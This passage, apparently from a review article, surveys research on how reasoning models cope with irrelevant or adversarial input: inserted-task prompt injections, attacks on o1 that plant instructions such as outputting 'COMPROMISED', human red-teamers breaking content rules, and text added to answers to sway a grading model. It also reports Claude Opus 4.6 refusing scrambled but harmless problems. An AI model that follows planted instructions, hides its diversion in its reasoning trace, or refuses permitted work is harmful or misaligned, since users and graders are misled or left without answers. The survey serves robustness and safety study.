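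They tested six reasoning models on general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, tool use and judging which of two answers is better. The table gives accuracy on two of these, with a range covering the five kinds of inserted task. "Instruction only" is the average accuracy for four standard injections that contain no inserted task.

| Model | General knowledge: clean (%) | Inserted task (%) | Instruction only (%) | Tool use: clean (%) | Inserted task (%) | Instruction only (%) |
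|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.0 | 84.9–89.9 | 88.9 | 55.3 | 52.5–53.7 | 53.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 17.1–58.8 | 50.4 | 32.9 | 20.2–27.3 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.3 | 7.9–23.1 | 15.3 | 56.4 | 34.5–52.7 | 56.6 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 74.9 | 2.8–15.1 | 13.1 | 28.0 | 18.8–21.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 | <1–12.8 | 1.6 | 55.6 | 36.3–49.2 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | <1 | <1 | 49.8 | 9.2–44.2 | 46.2 |

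R1 lost more than 88 points on general knowledge and more than 92 on mathematics, although the abstract describes losses of "up to 60%". Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate model under attack in nearly every condition, but an inserted logic puzzle still lowered its accuracy on mathematics from 98% to 69%.

A model's capability on clean input is a poor predictor of these losses. R1 was more accurate than its small distilled version on all five clean tests, but the distilled model was far more accurate on general knowledge and mathematics when the extra tasks were present. Qwen3-4B was also usually more robust than the larger Qwen3-8B.

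On general knowledge, instructions without a distracting task harmed most of the models about as much as instructions with one. This suggests that the models failed mainly because they followed the wrong instruction. That failure differs from using an irrelevant fact in a calculation, because a model may be able to tell the two tasks apart and still do the wrong one.

In tool use, by contrast, the instructions alone did little harm to five of the six models, but an inserted programming task cut R1's accuracy from 50% to 9%. Zhang and colleagues found no strong link between an inserted task's difficulty and the damage it did, and they attribute the damage to the extra reasoning itself. That explanation fits their results for tool use much better than their results for general knowledge.

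The inserted tasks also made some responses far longer. Adding a programming task increased R1-Distill-Llama-8B's average response length on the instruction-following test from about 2,100 tokens to 28,700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses barely changed in length on most tests.

A user may not notice the diversion, because many products show only the final answer. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify responses in which the model had been diverted. In 75% of these responses from R1 and 30% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trace contained work on the inserted task but the final answer showed no sign of it. Hidden diversion matters most when a model grades other people's work, since someone could add text to an answer to get a better grade. In the grading test, all the models except Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored below 5%, whichever task was inserted.

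Zhang and colleagues also compared models that always reason with hybrid models, which can answer with or without thinking (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B). They conclude that hybrids have no clear advantage if Claude is left out, and suggest that combining the two modes in training may even create weaknesses. The evidence for this is very weak, because without Claude only two hybrids remain, both from the same developer. They also ran the hybrids with thinking on, so the results don't show whether turning it off would help.

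They also don't show that reasoning models are easier to divert than general-purpose models, because the study didn't test any general-purpose models. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared the two types within model families, using a broad set of security attacks. The average success rates were similar, at 43% against reasoning models and 46% against the others.

### Training against inserted tasks

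Zhang and colleagues undid much of the damage with further training. They fine-tuned four of the smaller models on about 5,100 responses in which strong models had ignored an inserted task. They also tried preference training, which used 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses to make the good ones more likely.

Nearly all of the improvement came from fine-tuning, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on general knowledge under attack from 4.5% to 55.8%. Adding preference training brought it to 57.8%, but preference training alone left it at 4.9%. With both, the model was still 26 points below its 84% accuracy on clean input, and on instruction following it recovered only about 10 of the 48 points it had lost. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was less vulnerable to begin with, gained about 9 points on general knowledge.

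The training examples contained the same five kinds of inserted task as the tests, so the gains may partly reflect familiarity with those insertions. Weights & Biases reports that in the later CatAttack experiments, fine-tuning made some models more robust to the sentences they had trained on, but unseen sentences still caused failures.

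## Does thinking longer help a model set noise aside?

Thinking longer often helps a model follow instructions to ignore certain text, but it can also make a model worse at very easy questions that contain distractors. Researchers at OpenAI found that many attacks on the o1 models stopped working as the models reasoned for longer. When Claude Opus 4 had to count two objects in a prompt full of irrelevant statistics, longer reasoning lowered its accuracy from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the tasks and in whether the researchers imposed the extra length or only observed it.

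### Attacks on o1 at different levels of reasoning

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how much computation o1-preview and o1-mini spent on reasoning, and measured how often attacks succeeded. The tasks closest to input noise were mathematics problems, ranging from simple sums to competition questions. Each prompt contained a passage that the attacker controlled, and told the model to ignore it. The attacker tried to make the model give one of three wrong answers: 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven.

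One attack filled the passage with many solved examples that all ended in the wrong kind of answer. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. OpenAI had not trained the models against these attacks. In another test, the model answered a factual question from a web page with inserted instructions to output "COMPROMISED", and more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most settings.

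The clearest numbers come from an experiment in which forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, on subjects such as extremism and self-harm. The testers didn't know which of five reasoning levels the model was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between. Zaremba and colleagues then tested each level with the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four. The share that worked was 36% at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. This second comparison slightly favors the highest level, because the prompts tested at the lowest level had all worked against a model that was reasoning more.

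Breaking content rules is a different problem from handling noise, and even the mathematics tasks differ from most noise tests. The prompt marked the text to ignore, so the model had to follow a rule rather than judge what was relevant. An attack also counted as successful only if the model gave the attacker's chosen answer. Any other wrong answer counted as a failed attack, so an attack success rate of zero doesn't show that accuracy was unharmed.

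Extra reasoning did not always help. It did little against attacks that exploited unclear rules, such as requests for information with both harmless and harmful uses. In some of the mathematics tasks, attacks at first succeeded more often as reasoning increased from a very low level, apparently because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern. At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of responses with the most reasoning than in those with a median amount. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the model had got stuck in unproductive loops in the longest responses.

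Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its budget, they cut off the reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If it was about to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going. In one task, the model received an instruction and some data that contained a hidden, unrelated instruction. QwQ-32B ignored the hidden instruction about 35% of the time with a budget of 100 tokens and about 75% of the time with 16,000.

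The prompt again contained an explicit rule, not to follow instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model having more room to notice and apply the rule. But 100 tokens is only a few sentences, so part of the gain may come from no longer cutting the model's reasoning short. Refusals of harmful requests showed no clear improvement. Longer traces were also more likely to contain the forbidden material, which made models less secure against anyone who could read the trace.

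### Counting two pieces of fruit

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning hurts performance. In the simplest task, the prompt begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange", followed by one to five distractors, such as statements about probabilities or snippets of Python code. It ends with a question about how many fruits you have, and the answer is always 2.

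The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. To impose a length, they told the model to use all of a set number of reasoning tokens, or set OpenAI's models to low, medium or high effort. To study natural length, they set no target, collected five answers to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning. They then compared accuracy at each rank across all the questions.

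| Model | Mathematical distractors, imposed length | Mathematical distractors, natural length | Code distractors, imposed length | Code distractors, natural length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall | Falls from nearly 100% to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Falls from 70% to 30% with five distractors | No clear trend | No clear trend |
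| o3 | Stable | Slight fall | Rises | Rises with one distractor, mixed with more |

o3 looks the most robust, but it also wrote shorter traces than the other two on the mathematical version, so it had less opportunity to go wrong. A rising trend doesn't imply high accuracy either. With code distractors and imposed lengths, OpenAI's models improved as they reasoned more but remained less accurate than Claude Opus 4, even after its decline.

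OpenAI's models had a different weakness. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people and the probability that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. o3 often tried to solve the famous puzzle instead of answering "1". When the researchers set how long o3 should reason, it became more accurate as they added distractors, probably because the extra text made the puzzle harder to recognise.

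The traces suggest that the errors arose when models focused on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then returned to the distractors, often trying to use every piece of information in the prompt. Using all the information helps when all of it is relevant, as it usually is in school problems.

Longer reasoning doesn't lower accuracy on every task with irrelevant text. Gema and colleagues found that models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer on GSM-IC, a set of school problems with one irrelevant sentence each. They had to build new tasks to produce the decline, so their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does.

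### Why a long answer may be a symptom

Natural length is weak evidence about the effect of thinking longer, because a model may write more when it is already confused. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that both reasoning and non-reasoning models write more on harder problems, so a comparison across questions would confuse length with difficulty. *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), which also ranks answers within each question, points out that comparing repeated answers to one question removes this difference. But an early mistake in one of the five attempts may still cause both the extra length and the wrong answer.

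This alone could make accuracy fall steeply as answers get longer. Suppose a model gets confused on 20% of attempts, and its confused answers are right half the time and always longer than its other answers, which are right 98% of the time. Suppose also that length itself has no effect. The shortest of five answers would then be right 98% of the time and the longest only 66%, because the longest is a confused one whenever any of the five is.

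*Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that shorter answers also tend to be more accurate in general, so a drop in accuracy as answers get longer under noise doesn't necessarily mean that the noise is distracting the model. A steeper drop with noise than without it would be more informative, and Lee and colleagues report this for hard negatives in NoisyBench. But even the steeper drop could just mean that hard negatives confuse models more often and that models write more when confused.

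Experiments that edit the trace provide better evidence. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) describes one in which removing failed lines of reasoning from the trace significantly improved results. This suggests that failed reasoning continues to hurt results while it remains in the trace, which is a more specific problem than having too many tokens.

Gema and colleagues also tested nine models on logic puzzles, most of which contained distracting clues, and the results depended on how reasoning length was set. When they imposed a length, four of the models became more accurate as they reasoned more, and the other five showed no clear trend. When they let the length vary naturally, all nine were less accurate in their longer answers. The OpenAI study found the same contrast within a single experiment. Requesting more reasoning usually made attacks less successful, but among responses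 at the same requested level, unusually long ones were more vulnerable.

Tests that impose a reasoning length give better evidence, although researchers control that length only loosely. Models don't always use the number of tokens requested, so *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measures how many they actually use. Gema and colleagues found only a modest link between the two numbers. Telling a model to use thousands of tokens to count fruit may also push it to find a use for the distractors, so they repeated the test with a prompt saying that the model needn't use its whole budget. The Claude models still became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Claude's decline is therefore fairly good evidence that longer thinking can itself do harm. R1's much larger decline is not, because it appeared only with natural lengths.

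### The RICH hypothesis

Extra reasoning helped less against image attacks than against text attacks. In the OpenAI study, a version of o1 that reads images misclassified 46% of pictures whose pixels an attacker had adjusted, and it still misclassified 39% at the highest level of reasoning. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures and proposes an explanation, the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). According to this hypothesis, extra computation at answer time helps more when the parts of the attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. The proposed reason is that a model can't follow an instruction to ignore tampering if the tampering prevents it from making sense of the input.

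The hypothesis predicts that models whose training has already made them robust will gain more from extra computation than fragile models will. It also predicts that fragile models will start to benefit if the attack is weak enough to keep the input close to their training data.

McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related models that read images, with no, a little, and a lot of adversarial training (training on attacked examples). An attacker with full access to each model changed the pixels step by step until the model misdescribed an object, for example by calling a football a cube. As a defence, the prompt included a correct description of the object, which the model was supposed to trust over the image. The researchers increased computation by repeating this description.

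With the description repeated five times, the most robust model withstood 63.2 attack steps on average, compared with 25.4 without it. The untrained model improved only from 6.2 to 7.4 steps. When the researchers limited the attacker to smaller changes, the lightly trained model also improved noticeably, from 18.8 steps to 27.2. These results fit the predictions. But most of the robust model's gain came from including the description once, which raised its average to 50.8 steps, and the further gain from repeating it was within the margin of error. The description also supplies the correct answer, which is quite different from giving a model more time to think.

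In a second test, which is closer to reasoning, models classified 200 attacked pictures and their clean originals, either immediately or after writing out their steps. The last two models in the table are much larger than the others and chose from 1,000 possible labels instead of 30. The noise gaps are calculated here from the published accuracies.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean: direct / with steps (%) | Attacked: direct / with steps (%) | Noise gap: direct / with steps (points) |
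|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5 / 82.0 | 38.0 / 44.5 | 31.5 / 37.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5 / 71.0 | 56.0 / 65.5 | 5.5 / 5.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 62.0 / 72.5 | 62.0 / 73.0 | 0.0 / −0.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5 / 68.5 | 27.0 / 27.5 | 36.5 / 41.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0 / 67.5 | 13.0 / 18.0 | 44.0 / 49.5 |

McDonald and colleagues emphasise that writing out steps significantly improved accuracy on attacked pictures only for the two models with adversarial training. This doesn't show that those two models gained more than the others. LLaVA-v1.5, which had no adversarial training, gained 6.5 points, and a related model with light adversarial training gained 9.5, a difference of only six pictures. The pattern across all five models is more convincing, because each model without adversarial training gained less on attacked pictures than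 on clean ones, while the two with it gained about the same on both.

Reasoning looks less helpful when measured by the noise gap than by accuracy. Writing out steps widened the gap for models without adversarial training. It barely changed the gap for adversarially trained models, where training had already nearly closed it, but it raised their accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures.

McDonald and colleagues also tested a true reasoning model, InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, with budgets of up to thousands of tokens per image. Longer reasoning made it significantly more robust only after they adversarially trained the part that processes images. This is their most relevant result, but like their others it concerns attacked images. For text, the hypothesis would predict that a model trained on prompts with irrelevant passages gains more from extra thinking than one trained only on clean prompts.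 The hypothesis would be hard to refute without an independent measure of how close a noisy prompt is to a model's training data.

### When irrelevant text shortens the reasoning

Noise can also change how much a model reasons, although the studies above assume that the researcher or the model controls this. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before olympiad mathematics problems and difficult science questions. All five reasoning models they tested wrote shorter traces. The reductions in the table are calculated from the published averages.

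| Model | Mathematics: clean / with Shakespeare (%) | Trace shorter by | Science: clean / with Shakespeare (%) | Trace shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 / 64.0 | 51% | 78.3 / 57.6 | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 / 67.8 | 43% | 85.1 / 82.1 | 44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 / 67.0 | 32% | 84.1 / 82.6 | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 / 70.8 | 21% | 81.6 / 78.0 | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 / 80.3 | 14% | 89.6 / 89.6 | 16% |

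On the mathematics problems, the models that shortened their traces more also lost more accuracy, without exception. This doesn't prove that the shortening caused the errors, because a model that is more sensitive to irrelevant text might show both effects independently. On the science questions, Gemini 3 Flash shortened its traces by 74% when an unrelated problem came earlier in the same conversation, but it lost less than one point of accuracy.

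The models mostly cut back on checking their answers. On a set of easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer only 12% sooner with irrelevant text added to the prompt, but wrote 36% less after that point. To test whether the added text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model rewrite them with different text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text and in 46% with 16,000 irrelevant tokens, when it also wrote "wait" less than half as often. Since the traces were the same up to the cut, the difference must come from the prompt.

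They also tested whether more thinking would help by adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to the end of traces written with Shakespeare in the prompt and letting the model continue. Gemma's accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 67.8% to 68.5%. When they removed the Shakespeare before the check, accuracy reached 71.8% for Gemma and 69.3% for Qwen. So longer thinking helped slightly at most while the noise was present, and checking worked better without it. This matches the much older finding that models answer better from a rewritten question when they can't also see the original. Some of the gain may be unrelated to noise, because a second check could also improve answers to clean problems.

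Asking for maximum effort from the start reduced the loss from 6.7 points to 3.9 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 5.7 to 2.9 for Gemma, but increased it from 9.8 to 12.1 for gpt-oss-120b. Qwen's improvement can't have come from longer reasoning, because its traces were slightly shorter than with the ordinary prompt.

Rodionov and colleagues then tried to correct the shortening by further training Olmo-3-7B-Think-SFT, a small open model trained on worked reasoning, on a tenth of its original data. They left some examples unchanged and put Shakespeare or unrelated conversations before the others. The table gives the results on 500 mathematics problems.

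| Text before the problem | Original model: accuracy (%) | Original model: tokens | After fine-tuning: accuracy (%) | After fine-tuning: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 2,671 | 96.1 | 2,869 |
| Unrelated conversation, 16,000 tokens | 92.2 | 1,781 | 94.5 | 2,674 |
| Unrelated conversation, 32,000 tokens | 89.1 | 1,611 | 89.8 | 2,606 |
| Shakespeare, 32,000 tokens | 91.4 | 1,908 | 93.8 | 2,806 |

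The fine-tuned model's traces were almost as long with irrelevant text as without it. Irrelevant text still lowered its accuracy by 1.6 to 6.3 points, compared with 2.3 to 5.4 for the original model. Restoring the length of the reasoning therefore did little or nothing to reduce the loss. At least on problems this easy, the shorter traces may be mainly a symptom of whatever the irrelevant text does to the model.

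### Recovering from errors in the trace

Another experiment left the question clean and tested whether models could recover from errors and interruptions in their own reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, interrupted correct traces from nine open reasoning models and altered them, for example by inserting a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. Each model then continued its own altered trace eight times. On nearly all problems, most of the continuations reached the correct answer, although the experiment used only problems that every model could solve.

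Expressions of doubt such as "wait" became more common just after an interruption. They became less common when another model had paraphrased the reasoning trace in a more confident style, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Recovering from an inserted Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the remaining reasoning by more than 200% on average, but two models account for much of that increase. For the other seven, the increase was between 53% and 167%.

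These results show that reasoning models are good at detecting when their own reasoning has gone wrong. The results are weaker evidence of how well models handle noise in the question, which stays in the prompt throughout and may look like part of the task.

### Which findings can be reconciled

The contrast between the o1 attacks and the fruit-counting task probably comes largely from how often models err with little or no reasoning. In the toy model of reasoning introduced earlier, the probability that a trace is using the irrelevant material settles at the same level as the trace grows, whatever the initial probability. Models were almost always right on the counting task without reasoning, so more steps could hardly improve their accuracy but could reduce it. Strong attacks often succeed against a model that reasons very little, so more steps can help much more. The same model could therefore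 look fragile in the counting study and robust in the attack study.

An explicit rule about which text to ignore should also make each step less likely to bring that text in. This would explain why the success rate of attacks on o1 fell to nearly zero instead of levelling off at a higher rate. Without such a rule, there may be a limit to what longer reasoning can achieve. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang et al., 2026) derives bounds which imply that chain-of-thought reasoning can't completely eliminate the effect of changes to the input. The toy model can't reproduce the attacks that first became more successful and then less, because it assumes the same chances at every step.

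Whether longer thinking helps also depends on the difficulty of the task. Olympiad problems take thousands of tokens to solve, so if irrelevant text cuts the reasoning short, the model may skip checks it needed. Counting two pieces of fruit takes almost no reasoning, and anything the model writes after the first few sentences is a chance to make a mistake.

Other findings still conflict. Claude Opus 4 got worse at counting when the researchers made it reason for longer, while o3 didn't, and o3's shorter traces only partly explain the difference. The effect of irrelevant text on the length of reasoning also varies between studies. It made traces longer in the counting task and in NoisyBench, had no detectable effect in Akimitsu's economics problems, and made traces much shorter in Rodionov and colleagues' experiments. Mathematical lemmas and proofs shortened the traces on olympiad problems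 about as much as Shakespeare did, so the variation doesn't seem to come from models working through relevant-looking text and skipping the rest. Placement could be the reason, since the lemmas came before the problem as background, while the distractors in the counting task came between the description and the question. None of these studies tested the same text in both positions.

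## Could training data or token budgets explain the differences?

Token budgets can explain some of the differences, and a tight budget can reverse which model looks better. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. The model solved 93% of school arithmetic problems with thinking off and 57% with it on. The two modes scored the same only when the limit was raised to about 2,048 tokens. Training data may matter as much, but its effect is harder to measure because models trained on different data usually also differ in size, age and default settings.

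### Size, age, training data and distillation

Researchers often compare a reasoning model with an older general-purpose model, which favours the reasoning model if robustness has improved over time for other reasons. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* found that irrelevant details in pictures reduced accuracy more for all six reasoning-tuned models than for their own base models. Comparing GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o in the same study might instead suggest that reasoning helps, because GPT-5 lost only 3.6 points of accuracy and GPT-4o lost 7.5. Comparing small open reasoning models with large commercial general-purpose ones favours the general-purpose models.

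Training data can bias a comparison in either direction. A model that saw a test problem during training may recall the answer instead of working it out. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving models only the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gave the correct final answer to 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older collection, but to none from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. AIME problems are also harder, so memory alone doesn't explain the contrast, but it is hard to see how a model could answer so many incomplete problems without remembering them.

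Memorizing test questions during training raises a model's accuracy on the clean versions. If noise changes the wording so much that the model can't recall the answer, the model looks more fragile than its reasoning is. When the noise is a single sentence added to the original wording, the model may still recall the answer, which would hide a weakness. Developers train reasoning models heavily on mathematics, so both problems are most likely in mathematics tests.

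Distillation probably makes reasoning models look less robust in comparisons than they are. Researchers favor distilled models because they are cheap to run, but these models were more easily distracted in the medical study by Vishwanath and colleagues.

### Default settings and temperature

Turning a hybrid model's reasoning off doesn't always work. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) compares 90 hybrid models with reasoning on and off, and checks how many reasoning tokens each one used, because several providers apply reasoning whatever the user requests. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, mentions an earlier study in which a provider accepted the setting but ignored it, returning identical output with reasoning on and off. Such failures make the two modes look more alike than they are. Counting a hybrid model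 as general-purpose because its reasoning is off by default has the same effect.

A temperature of zero may put reasoning models at a disadvantage. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of four-block stacking puzzles with ordinary sampling but almost none at temperature zero. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, tested its reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6, whereas the study of distracting pictures used deterministic decoding for every model.

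Even with suitable settings, scores on small tests vary a lot. Tu and colleagues estimate that the random seed and decoding settings alone can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points, which is as large as many of the differences in robustness between models.

### Output limits and truncation

A limit on output usually hurts reasoning models more, because the trace and the answer share it. If the trace uses up the limit, the model never gets to write its answer. Nie and colleagues express accuracy at a budget of *b* tokens as

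accuracy = *F* × *a*₁ + (1 − *F*) × *a*₂

where *F* is the share of responses that finish within the budget, *a*₁ is the accuracy of those responses and *a*₂ is the accuracy of the ones that get cut off. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of Qwen3-8B's responses with thinking on finished, and 99.0% of these were right. Of the rest, 31.8% were right, because the grading program could sometimes find the answer in an unfinished trace. Together these give the observed 57%.

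All of these problems were clean, but the formula shows how a token limit can create an accuracy gap between clean and noisy input. Suppose noise makes the traces longer, so that only 25% finish, and has no other effect. Accuracy falls by 8 points to 48.6%, even though finished and unfinished responses are each as accurate as before. If irrelevant text shortens the traces instead, as Rodionov and colleagues found, more responses finish, which offsets some of the accuracy lost to the noise.

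Commonly used token limits are low enough to affect scores. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 55% to 39% under a limit of 8,000 tokens, even without noise. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that average use without a tight limit ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus, and that models that wrote less generally lost less when the limit was lowered. Using the same limit for all models may therefore be unfair.

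Limits can also work against general-purpose models. Islam and colleagues allowed theirs only 128 tokens per answer, against thousands for the reasoning models.

Discarding unfinished responses doesn't make the comparison fair, because models tend to finish the easier questions. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) reports three scores: one for all questions, one for those that each model finished, and one for those that every model finished. Only the third score compares models on the same questions without truncation, and it may cover very few questions. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3-32B ran out on 59.7% of a set of difficult science questions, while Llama 3.3 70B ran out on 0.5%.

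### The Robust Reasoning Benchmark

Several of these problems affect a striking recent result on robustness. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways that a short program can reverse. The prompt explained how to recover the original text, except for the double-negation rewrites, which need no decoding.

| Type of rewrite | What changes | Example or description |
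|---|---|---|
| Substitution (3 rewrites) | Double negations, swapped meanings, or labels wrapped around words | "the not not least not not prime" |
| Mixing (3) | A second problem alternates with the first by line, word or character | The model must solve only problem A |
| Reversal (3) | The order of sentences, words, or characters within words | "tsael emirp rebmun" for "least prime number" |
| Grid (4) | The text follows a path through a grid | Down the first column, up the second, and so on |

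GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% across the 13 rewrites, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B-Thinking lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Most models lost little on the substitutions. The largest losses came from rewrites that broke words into separate characters. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 scored zero on some of these.

These rewrites count as input noise, but unlike ordinary noise, they also require the model to decode the text. Gemini scored 99% on the AIME 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. A model that fails the column version may just be bad at reading columns, so its failure is weak evidence of how it would handle an irrelevant paragraph.

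Golikov and colleagues counted any response that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens as wrong, so truncation probably accounts for some of the failures. When the text ran around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens per problem and solved none of them. The researchers describe these traces as long, unproductive loops, so a higher limit might not have helped. Qwen3 averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column version and solved 1% of the problems, so most of those failures must have another cause.

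Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, about as much as the weakest open models, but mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass its rules. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it isn't evidence that the model reasoned badly. The three commercial models lost 21% on average with Claude included and 5.5% without it.

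Counting refusals as errors lowers the score of the model that refuses more often, which may often be the general-purpose one. Tu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with an R1-distilled model of the same family and size on factual questions. The general-purpose model left 2,492 questions unanswered and the distilled model only 76, although their accuracy was almost identical on the questions that both attempted (17.4% and 17.5%). If noise makes a model refuse more often, counting those refusals as errors will overstate how much the noise impaired its ability to answer correctly. Scoring only the answered questions will understate the impairment if the model declines the hardest ones.

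All eight models in the Robust Reasoning Benchmark are reasoning models, so the study can't show whether reasoning training makes models more or less robust. General-purpose models might have lost even more accuracy than the open reasoning models did. The study does show that reasoning training doesn't guarantee robustness. The gap between commercial and open models could come from size, training data or effort settings (GPT-5.4 ran at "xhigh" effort and Claude at "max").

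### Several problems in one context

Golikov and colleagues ran a second experiment that needed no decoding. They put several unrelated mathematics problems in one prompt, in their original wording, and scored only the answer to the last one. Accuracy fell as the number of earlier problems increased for all the open models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters. The commercial models were more resilient.

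The researchers attribute the decline to "attention dilution", meaning that the model's own earlier work takes attention away from the current problem. In three of the open models, they found that the middle and later layers still gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier problems while the model was solving the fourth. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show that this attention caused the errors. Shorter reasoning is another possible cause, since Rodionov and colleagues found that an unrelated problem earlier in a conversation shortened the reasoning trace for the next one.

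The output limit may also have contributed. Golikov and colleagues raised it to 128,000 tokens, but that had to cover all the problems together, and some responses still ran out. Models that write long traces are more likely to reach the limit, and they also add more irrelevant text to their own context. A general-purpose model that solved each problem in a few hundred tokens would face a much easier version of the same test.

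### Comparing models at equal computation

A reasoning model may use many times more tokens than a general-purpose model, so its higher score could come from the extra computation rather than from better training. Budget matching removes this advantage by giving both models the same total number of tokens. For example, if the reasoning model uses 10,000 tokens per answer and the general-purpose model uses 1,000, the general-purpose model gets ten attempts. Tu and colleagues found that several published gains from reasoning training shrank or disappeared when they matched token budgets, prompts and test versions.

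Shojaee and colleagues made this kind of comparison on puzzles with no noise. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against V3, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. The puzzles included Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Adding disks makes the puzzle longer without changing its rules. The results fell into three regimes:

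- On easy puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens.
- On puzzles of medium difficulty, the thinking models did better even at equal computation.
- On the hardest puzzles, both kinds of model failed almost completely, although the thinking models held out for somewhat longer.

The matching method was generous to the non-thinking models because it counted a success if any attempt was right. Extra attempts are only useful when the right answer can be recognised. A program can check a list of moves, but a user with an ordinary question usually can't tell which of ten answers is correct.

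The regimes suggest that task difficulty could determine which model does better under noise. Many noise tests use school arithmetic, where a general-purpose model may need no extra reasoning. A test with harder problems could favour reasoning models for reasons unrelated to the noise.

Shojaee and colleagues also compared the models on ordinary mathematics tests. With equal computation, the thinking and non-thinking models scored about the same on MATH-500, but the thinking models did better on AIME 2024 and had a larger lead on AIME 2025. Harder problems could explain the widening gap, but human contestants did better in 2025 than in 2024, so the 2025 problems may have been easier. The gap may instead have been smaller on the older tests because the models had seen more of those problems in training. Shojaee and colleagues say it isn't clear how much of reasoning models' gains come from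 more mathematical training data, more computation per answer or reinforcement learning.

### The token-limit objection

In response to the finding that reasoning models fail completely on hard puzzles, Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the models were running into limits on output rather than on reasoning. Tower of Hanoi with *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, and each move takes about 10 tokens to write. Twelve disks therefore need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need about 82,000, which is more than the 64,000-token limit.

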